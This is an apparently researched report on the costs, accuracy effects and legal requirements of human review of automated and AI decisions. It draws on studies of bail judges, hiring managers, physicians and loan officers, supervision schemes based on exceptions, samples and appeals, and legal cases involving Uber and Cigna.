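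The amount of output that people might have to check is growing quickly. The average business user's weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, according to Newsroom America. Many requests are quick questions that nobody would formally review. But if a company required a person to approve each result, and each approval took as long as before, it would need 3.5 times as many hours of review for this work. Few companies have probably hired on that scale.

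### What employees and managers report

Surveys cover many more workplaces, but they rely on people's estimates of their own time. The programmers in METR's experiment thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Many of the surveys also come from software vendors, who tend to sell a remedy for the problem their surveys describe.

Workday, the company in the hiring lawsuit described earlier, surveyed 3,200 employees and managers for a report published in January 2026. It found that workers spend nearly 40% of the time AI saves them on rework, which includes correcting mistakes, rewriting text and checking output. This is close to the 42% of the gross gain lost in the illustration with an 85% success rate, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the survey covers everything from short emails to long reports.

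In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American office workers by BetterUp, a coaching company, and researchers at Stanford, 40% said they had been sent poor AI-generated work in the previous month. Those workers estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. This time doesn't appear on the timesheet of the person who used the AI. It is the clearest example of lost time unrelated to legal review, and careful checking by the sender might have reduced it.

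Neither survey separated checking done because the output might be wrong from checking required by a law, a contract or an insurer. Workday's category combines correction and verification, so even if the 40% figure is right, a company couldn't use it to estimate the effect of the law. The law would use up none of the gain if all of the rework was correction, but nearly 20% of it if half of the rework was compulsory checking of good output.

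In a survey by Sage, which sells accounting software, only 9% of respondents planned broad unattended processing, in which the software processes transactions with nobody watching. This suggests most finance teams expect to keep paying for some supervision. It doesn't show how much, because a respondent who rejects broad unattended processing might still let the software pay small invoices alone. Finance staff also have good reasons of their own to keep checking, since a payment to the wrong account can be hard to recover.

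### Official estimates of the cost of compliance

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the time users of a high-risk system spend on human oversight would cost about 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year. It estimated separately that meeting the act's requirements would cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a typical high-risk system worth 170,000 euros, or roughly 4% of the price.

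The Commission's oversight estimate is very low for a company that makes many decisions. At 40 euros an hour, it would pay for 125 to 200 hours a year, or 30 to 48 minutes per working day. The example lender spends about 500,000 euros a year on reading its refusals. Even one analyst monitoring the system full-time would cost about 80,000 euros, ten times the Commission's upper figure.

The estimate makes more sense if the Commission had light monitoring in mind, which is consistent with the wording of Article 14. An analyst who already watches a bank's credit models might need another half hour a day to meet the act's requirements. On that reading, the AI Act itself would use up very little of automation's gain. For the lender, 48 minutes a day is less than 0.2% of the 500 hours its software saves.

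The figure is also a forecast, which the Commission made before companies had to comply and before the final text settled what deployers must do. It is most useful as a warning against reading the act as requiring case-by-case review. At ten minutes a file, the budget the Commission forecast would cover 750 to 1,200 reviews a year, and the lender would reach that number within four days.

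## What human review does to the quality of decisions

Reviewers' time is worth paying for only if they make better decisions than the software. They correct some of its mistakes, miss others and sometimes overrule it when it is right. Economists measured these effects in hiring and bail before language models were common, and medical researchers have since run trials with newer systems.

### Earlier studies of overrides

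*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The data cover 91,000 hires by 445 managers after the companies introduced the test. A hire counted as an exception if a higher-rated applicant went unhired.

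Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When the exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points), job tenure was 6% to 7% shorter. Early departures were expensive for these companies because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. Higher productivity might have made up for the shorter tenure, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of it in the output figures, which were available for about a quarter of hires.

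Managers were not assigned at random. The data also don't show job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green one had declined would look like an exception. As a check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at green applicants whom a manager had passed over for a red one and then hired in a later month. These green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants, which suggests that many exceptions were mistakes.

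The best evidence on overrides comes from American bail courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

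It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar groups of defendants. Angelova and colleagues used the judges who released nearly everyone to estimate how often defendants at each risk level would misbehave. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge would not look less accurate just for being stricter.

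Judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, had about as much experience as their colleagues and used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they reported giving more weight to information the algorithm didn't have, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after another released defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence.

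The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise for a court to identify the best tenth and let only those judges override the algorithm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same problem in lending, where a few people may outperform the model but nobody has worked out how to pick them in advance.

Judges who override an algorithm badly can do worse than the algorithm alone and still decide better with its score than without it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending.

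*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone when they were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

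### Newer systems in medicine and lending

Most of the systems in that analysis were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract the results. Their October 2026 update covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

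The second figure is less certain because it is based on only 171 effects, from the experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between studies, and people checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. But the pattern has now appeared in two sets of experiments that barely overlap and that used different kinds of AI.

Medicine has some of the most direct comparisons. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of the 50 physicians in their trial access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access scored a median of 76% on written cases, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians.

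A better way for clinicians and AI to work together can close most of that gap. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and criticised both. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the combined scores, so the trial doesn't show that the clinicians added to the AI's accuracy.

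The order of the two opinions also affected the AI. When it was given the clinician's answer first, its supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A company that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold each side's answer from the other until both have finished.

In August 2026 an essay in the medical journal JAMA argued that once AI consistently outperforms physicians, their corrections are likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay relied partly on a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of its authors have financial interests in medical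 AI.

In a randomised experiment on real car loans, described in *Rise of the Machines* (2024), algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. This casts doubt on the common practice of letting software approve the easy applications and sending the doubtful ones to a person, as the FHA's scorecard does. However, the experiment did not test people who review an algorithm's decisions.

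Other studies of lenders are more favourable to reviewers. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose loan officers make the final decision after an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they collected and used "soft" information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that is hard to quantify. They added less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. In a separate field experiment, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

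*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, found that when bankers had the final say over AI investment advice, their overrides were not as harmful as some people had feared. So the pattern from bail and hiring doesn't hold everywhere. None of these newer studies covers insurance claims or customer service, and the hiring evidence comes from a simple test score, so any conclusion about current systems in those fields is an extrapolation.

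### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason is automation bias, which researchers usually measure by planting mistakes in the machine's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

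Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians were given advice with deliberate errors on three of the cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than those given sound advice. The effect of reading bad advice was probably larger, because the advice was wrong on only half of the cases and, as NEJM Clinician notes, only about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

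Reviewers do better when they are shown which answers need more scrutiny. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in half the cases. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

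A clearer display may not make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in user studies that people checking AI agents' work missed small errors with large effects. An improved interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy was about the same. That could be dangerous in a company that judges its reviewers by speed or confidence.

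Rare errors make the reviewer's job harder. If 2% of decisions are wrong and each file takes ten minutes, a reviewer sees one error in about eight hours of reading. At one error in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer sees one in about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. In the experiments above, 30% to 50% of the cases contained planted errors, so the results can't show how well anyone stays alert through a month of correct decisions.

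The effects of workload are also uncertain. The Pakistani trial's registration on MedPath lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial gave everyone the same 75 minutes and didn't test these factors. Some indirect evidence comes from *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, which reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. A tight quota can make answers harder to verify because, for example, a loan reviewer with two minutes per file can't ring an employer to confirm a salary.

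Fear of blame can influence reviewers too. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. This is consistent with judges feeling safer about a risky release if they can point to the algorithm afterwards.

Scrutinizing reviewers more closely may not make them more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants changed little. A company that threatens to punish its reviewers for mistakes may similarly make them agree with the software more often without improving their decisions.

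### Counting the errors that reviewers add

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches half of the errors, and wrongly overturns 1% of the 980 correct decisions. The reviewer removes 10 errors and adds 9.8, which leaves 19.8. At ten minutes per decision, the company has paid for about 167 hours of work and has almost as many wrong decisions as before, though about half of them now affect different people.

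The reviewer in this example is right 98% of the time when deciding whether to overrule the software, but the software is correct so often that even a low rate of false alarms cancels the benefit of catching its errors. The table shows the results for the same reviewer with better or worse software.

| Software's errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors the reviewer removes | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors left |
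|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

Review reduces errors by 41% when the software makes 100 of them, but multiplies errors by ten when it makes only one. A real reviewer would probably overturn fewer decisions as the software improved, but would then likely catch fewer of the remaining errors too. If the software makes 20 errors and the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each, review reduces errors only if the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than about 1.02% of correct decisions.

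Some errors cost more than others, which a count of errors doesn't show. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all loan refusals. The software's errors are refusals of good applicants, and the reviewer's errors are approvals of bad ones. If the lender loses $500 of profit on each good applicant it refuses and $5,000 on each bad loan, the reviewer saves the lender $5,000 but loses it $49,000, a net loss of $44,000 before wages.

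That calculation leaves out the harm to applicants. If each wrongful refusal costs the applicant another $5,000, catching ten of them is worth $55,000 in total, and review does $6,000 more good than harm. But at $40 an hour, the reviewer's time costs about $6,700, so review still isn't quite worthwhile. If the lender had to pay for the applicants' losses, its calculation would match the one for society as a whole, as in the break-even test described earlier.

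Review looks much more worthwhile for outgoing payments. Suppose the software's 20 errors are fraudulent payments of $10,000 each that it let through, and each legitimate payment the reviewer wrongly blocks costs $50 in delay and complaints. The same reviewer would save $100,000, and the wrongly blocked payments would cost $490. Companies therefore have good reason to have large payments reviewed, even by someone who would be useless at reviewing loan refusals.

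### When review adds most

Review is most likely to help when the reviewer knows something relevant that the software doesn't. This best explains the results for the bail judges who beat the algorithm and the loan officers who used soft information. An employee who only rereads the credit file the software used doesn't have this advantage, but one who phones the applicant about a missing payslip might.

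It also helps if people and software make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of humans and AI systems together were more accurate than either alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. But the study combined many opinions, which is different from giving one employee a veto. A hospital could ask several doctors about a difficult case, whereas a lender could hardly afford several underwriters for each small loan.

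Dividing the work may also be better than having a person check all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. A lender could have an employee verify an applicant's income and let the software calculate the risk. The employee would then contribute information without having to guess whether the score was right.

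### Lobel's case for comparing machines with people

If people often make good software's decisions worse, a law that requires a person in every decision can do harm. Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that lawmakers judge AI by its absolute risks and forget to ask whether people are any safer. Lobel wants them to compare machines and people on six points: performance, scale and access, how well each can be explained, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability.

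Where a machine performs better than people, Lobel thinks the law should encourage automation, sometimes require it, and in some circumstances forbid people to intervene. Existing law almost never does this. Lobel thinks this is partly because people prefer the status quo, distrust what seems artificial and overrate their own abilities.

Lobel's main precedent comes from aviation. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. The rule takes moment-to-moment control away from pilots, but they stay in the cockpit to supervise. It is therefore a better precedent for banning case-by-case human review than for leaving software unsupervised.

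Comparing the machine with a person also leaves out the arrangement most of these laws are meant to produce, in which the two work together. The meta-analyses suggest that this omission matters less than one might expect, since adding a person to a clearly better machine usually makes the decisions worse. But there are exceptions, such as the best bail judges, and a law based on the average result would forbid their good overrides along with everyone else's bad ones.

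Accountability is a better argument for making an executive responsible for an automated system than for putting a reviewer on every file. Some defenders of human review would say that it serves accountability as well as accuracy, since a person harmed by a decision should be able to find someone who answers for it. But Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's answer although nobody had reviewed it, and an employee who signs hundreds of files a day may have little control over the outcome.

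The argument from dignity is harder to answer with accuracy figures. Someone who knowingly accepts a slightly worse decision in order to be heard by another person isn't necessarily making a mistake. Lobel treats such choices as irrational, citing experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. In the example with 20 errors, review took 167 hours and didn't change the number of errors, but a society could reasonably decide that respectful treatment was worth that time, provided the reviewers read the files.

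The evidence better supports contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision. An applicant who appeals can give the reviewer useful grounds for an override, such as a payslip or an explanation of an error in a credit report. Discretion also lets staff respond to goals that a prediction leaves out, according to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising. But discretion can also reintroduce bias. The study cites Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override low-risk scores when the defendant was Black.

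The last reply is that average accuracy can hide rare but very large failures. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, a faulty update makes the lender's software wrongly refuse 500 people. This adds only half an error a day on average, so software that is normally 98% accurate would still be 97.95% accurate overall. Human mistakes are rarely so concentrated, because underwriters don't all start making the same mistake on the same day.

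Reviewers might notice such a failure, but the experiments give reason to doubt it. Physicians in the Pakistani trial were misled even though half of the AI's advice was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians an AI system that sorted fictitious patients incorrectly. The physicians struggled to learn that the system was wrong, even though feedback on each treatment revealed the mistake. Reviewers may also lose the skills they would need in an emergency. Medical Economics reports that this has already happened to some endoscopists who worked with AI. A lender would probably detect a faulty update sooner by counting refusals each day than by having people read them one at a time.

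## Cheaper forms of supervision and their legal limits

Firms can keep a person responsible for automated decisions without paying someone to review each one. They can send only doubtful or high-value cases to staff, check a random sample, review decisions only when someone appeals, limit what the software may do, or have other software check its decisions.

The lender from the earlier examples makes 10,000 loan decisions in about ten days. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 1,667 hours. The lender could instead combine three checks that take less time.

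| Check | Cases | Minutes per case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions that the software sends to staff | 800 | 20 | 267 |
| A 2% random sample of the other 9,200 | 184 | 10 | 31 |
| Appeals from applicants | 300 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | | | 448 |

The combination takes 27% of the time that full review takes. Deciding every application by hand would take 5,000 hours, so full review uses up a third of the time automation saves before review is counted, and the combination uses up about 9%.

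Whether the combination catches enough errors depends mostly on how many of them are among the exceptions. Suppose 200 of the decisions are wrongful refusals, and reviewers catch half of the errors they see. Full review would correct 100. If half of the errors are among the 800 exceptions, staff correct 50 of those and about one more in the sample. If a fifth of the people still wrongly refused appeal and win, that corrects another 30, for a total of 81. But if the software is as likely to be wrong when its confidence is high as when it is low, the exceptions contain only 16 of the errors, and the total falls to about 48.

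### Exceptions, samples and appeals

A firm usually picks exceptions by rule, such as scores near the cut-off, large loans or documents that contradict each other. These rules miss errors that put a score far from the cut-off. For example, a credit report that mixes up two people with the same name may produce a very low score. Exception review also gives people the hardest cases, on which they did much worse than the algorithm in the car-loan experiment described earlier. The extra ten minutes per file are best spent getting information the software lacks. A proper review changes the legal status of the 800 files but not of the other 9,200.

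The random sample of 184 files corrects almost nothing, because it contains only about two of the 100 errors outside the exceptions. It is useful because it estimates how often the software is wrong in decisions nobody reviews. The estimate is rough, and about one sample in seven would contain no errors. But if a faulty update tripled the error rate, the sample would contain about six. The number of files needed hardly depends on volume, so a lender with 100,000 decisions could learn almost as much from a sample of 184. Samples give directors the error reports they need and help a deployer monitor its system, as the EU's AI Act will require, but they do nothing for applicants whose files aren't drawn.

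Appeals take the most time per case, but the applicant often brings new evidence. Appeals miss people who don't know that something went wrong or who give up. A fall in appeals could mean that the software has improved or that the appeal form has become harder to find. Appeals can provide the human intervention that British law requires and the review that Colorado requires where "commercially reasonable". But they can't turn an automated decision into a human one, because the person steps in only after the decision has taken effect.

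### Limits on what the software may do

A spending or action limit takes almost no staff time until a case exceeds it. Contracts often set such limits, and a firm can also build them into its own systems.

Limits on single actions miss small harms that add up. Software with a $5,000 limit could wrongly charge 2,000 customers $50 each, a total of $100,000, without needing approval. It could also split a $12,000 payment into three of $4,000. A firm therefore needs a limit on daily totals too.

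Pausing an automated process until a person can review the case can also cause harm. A bank might let software freeze an account that looks fraudulent until an employee can examine it. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says such a freeze can itself be a significant decision because the customer loses access to the money.

A firm can sometimes avoid British rules on automated decisions by having a person set a simple rule in advance. If a shop decides which payment cards it accepts and software rejects the others, the ICO treats the decision as the shop's own. This exemption is narrow and doesn't cover a lettings platform that assesses people's rental history and payment behaviour, even though people designed the system. A credit score is much closer to the lettings platform than to the card rule.

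### Using software to check software

A second AI system can check all 10,000 decisions for very little money. If it catches 90% of the 200 errors, 20 remain, far fewer than the human reviewers in the example leave.

That result assumes the checker fails independently of the system it checks. Suppose half the errors come from something the two systems share, such as false data in a credit file, and the checker misses them all. Then 110 errors remain, more than five times as many as the lender expected. Two models from different vendors might avoid some shared flaws, but they will still agree about a loan if both use the same false file.

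Bank supervisors recognise this problem in models generally. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* tells banks to consider the combined risk of their models, including "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies". It also accepts comparison with other models as one way to test a model, so a bank can use a second model as a check but should find out what it shares with the first.

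If the checker also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, reviewing those at 20 minutes each takes staff another 163 hours. That is still less time than reviewing everything, and sending disagreements to people is probably the best use of a checker. In the trial with ChatGPT-5.1 described earlier, physicians did better when they saw a rating of each answer based on three other models.

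Having software check a decision doesn't meet any duty to involve a person. If one program refuses a loan and another approves the refusal, the decision is still solely automated.

### Which rules would accept the combination

At the lender's usual rate, 3,000 of the 10,000 decisions are refusals. Even if all 800 exceptions were refusals, more than 2,100 refusals would go out without anyone reading them, and whether the arrangement is legal depends on those.

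| Rules | Would they accept the combination? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the unread refusals fit an exception, such as necessity for a contract |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Yes, with notice, a chance to respond and human intervention on request; tighter limits apply to sensitive data |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, if applicants can get an explanation and a human review |
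| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably, if trained staff can override and stop the system |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Yes, if the lender also sends the required notices and its appeal reviewers consider the primary evidence |
| Federal Housing Administration rules | Only if the exceptions include every application that the agency's algorithm refers |
| State laws on medical cover, if these were refusals of treatment | Often not, because many require a clinician to decide each refusal on medical grounds |

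Britain's looser rules are fairly new. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply retroactively, so a lender that used this arrangement in 2025 would still have to defend it under the old Article 22.

A European lender that doubts it can rely on an exception can simply have a person read all 3,000 refusals. At ten minutes each, this takes 500 hours, only 52 more than the combination. Appeals and a sample of approvals would add more hours, but the lender would have a much stronger case that a person made each refusal. The combination saves much more time for a firm with too many adverse decisions to read.

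The risk of getting this wrong has also grown. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million under the GDPR's Article 22 and its rules on informing people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, and drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority investigated the years 2018 to 2022 after 171 French drivers complained, and that its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human".

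*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed. The fine also punishes Uber for informing drivers badly, so only part of it is for the missing reviewers. But it is nearly 1,700 times the Hamburg fine described earlier, so a large company could no longer use the Hamburg fine as a guide to its own exposure.

### The reviewer who approves everything

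A firm can also cut the cost of supervision by keeping a reviewer on every case but letting the reviews become very short. The law increasingly treats this as no supervision, although it is formally the strictest kind.

The ICO lists what a person must do for involvement to count as meaningful, and most of it comes down to three things:

- Authority: the reviewer has the discretion to change the decision and gets the case while a change is still possible.
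- Information: the reviewer considers the relevant data behind the decision, and not just the score.
- Competence: the reviewer has the training to understand how the system works, what its limits are and how it can go wrong.

In practice, a fourth requirement is that the reviewer has enough time, though the ICO sets no minimum. A reviewer cannot weigh payslips, bank statements and a credit history in four seconds. The ICO also tells firms to record how the person took part, which makes a very short review easier to discover.

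These criteria apply to each decision, so a firm does not meet them by having staff review only some cases carefully. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the regulator examined believed their automated recruitment tools only supported managers' decisions. In one case study, the software rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review every score but reads mainly the green applications and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time.

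That manager is doing a kind of exception review, but focusing on the wrong applicants. The employer benefits from reading the green group's files because it wants to hire from that group, but applicants in the red group have the strongest legal claim to a proper review. The ICO says employers can either review every candidate meaningfully or admit that the decisions are automated and provide the required legal safeguards. For a British employer with thousands of applicants, the second option will often be much cheaper.

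The recruitment findings are also a reason to doubt what firms say about their own supervision. In a British government survey cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, 67% said they checked it significantly, and 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment study would probably have given similar answers.

A low override rate can mean that the reviewer isn't checking properly or that the software makes few mistakes. If the software gets 2% of decisions wrong and a reviewer catches half of those mistakes, 1,000 files should produce about ten justified overrides, so a reviewer with none almost certainly isn't reading the files properly. If the software gets only 0.1% wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes would still find none in 1,000 files about 60% of the time. A firm could find out which explanation is right by planting files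 with known mistakes in the queue. This would also measure the reviewer's catch rate, which companies rarely know.

The British tests could still change. The ICO consulted on its draft guidance until 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-known example of very fast review comes from the American health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, March 2023) reported that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Company documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total, whereas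 they would have taken 50,000 hours at ten minutes per claim.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for a Maryland man, himself a physician, as not "medically necessary". Internal records showed that the Cigna doctor who signed the denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argued that their plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that California law let only a qualified clinician deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna replied that its doctors reviewed the claims and chose whether to approve or deny them.

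Judge Dale Drozd rejected that defence in March 2025, at a stage when he had to assume the patients' allegations were true. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, he wrote that Cigna could not read its plans to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) adds that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm. Pushing the button would fail the ICO's tests for much the same reason, although the judge was interpreting different rules.

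Drozd's ruling let three of the six plaintiffs proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The other three could not, because Cigna had evidence that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims. Drozd also dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied both that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' insurance claims broke federal benefits law.

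No court has yet decided whether Cigna did anything wrong. One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case on 12 August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are giving evidence for this case and a similar one in Connecticut at the same time. In the stipulation, the two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose this. The court had scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027.

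The case is about who made the decisions, so it may never establish how often PxDx was right. Even if nearly every denial was correct, the patients could argue that they didn't get the review their plans promised. An insurer that puts this promise in its plans therefore has to pay for real reviews. Removing the promise wouldn't have been enough to protect Cigna, because the patients also rely on California's rule about clinicians.

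### What supervisors expect of banks and insurers

Financial supervisors mostly expect firms to match the amount of supervision to the risk, which suits reviewing samples and exceptions better than reviewing every case. The main US guidance for banks is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued on 17 April 2026. It replaced most of the guidance the agencies had used since 2011, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA.

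Under SR 26-2, a bank first judges a model's importance by its purpose and how heavily the bank's decisions depend on it. For an unimportant model, keeping it on a list and watching for changes may be enough. An important model needs testing before use, regular comparison of its output with actual results, and "effective challenge" by experts. The experts need enough knowledge, independence and standing in the bank to get the model changed. These conditions resemble the ICO's tests for a reviewer, but the Federal Reserve applies them to people who examine the model rather than those who approve individual loans.

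Comparing output with results works less well for refusals, because a bank never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could follow the guidance closely and still know very little about its wrongful refusals unless people examine a sample of the applications it refused.

SR 26-2 covers conventional credit-scoring models and other AI, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them under its own risk management. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

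In July 2026 the agencies were still planning to ask for public comments on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA. Until they issue something more specific, a bank that replaces its scoring model with an AI agent loses fairly detailed guidance on how to supervise it well. Its risk managers may well respond by having a person review every file again.

The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion in August 2025 on insurers' use of AI systems that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk. EIOPA expects insurers to assess the risk of each use and scale their controls, including human oversight, to match that risk. An insurer could therefore reasonably let software settle small claims for damaged luggage and keep people on disputed injury claims.
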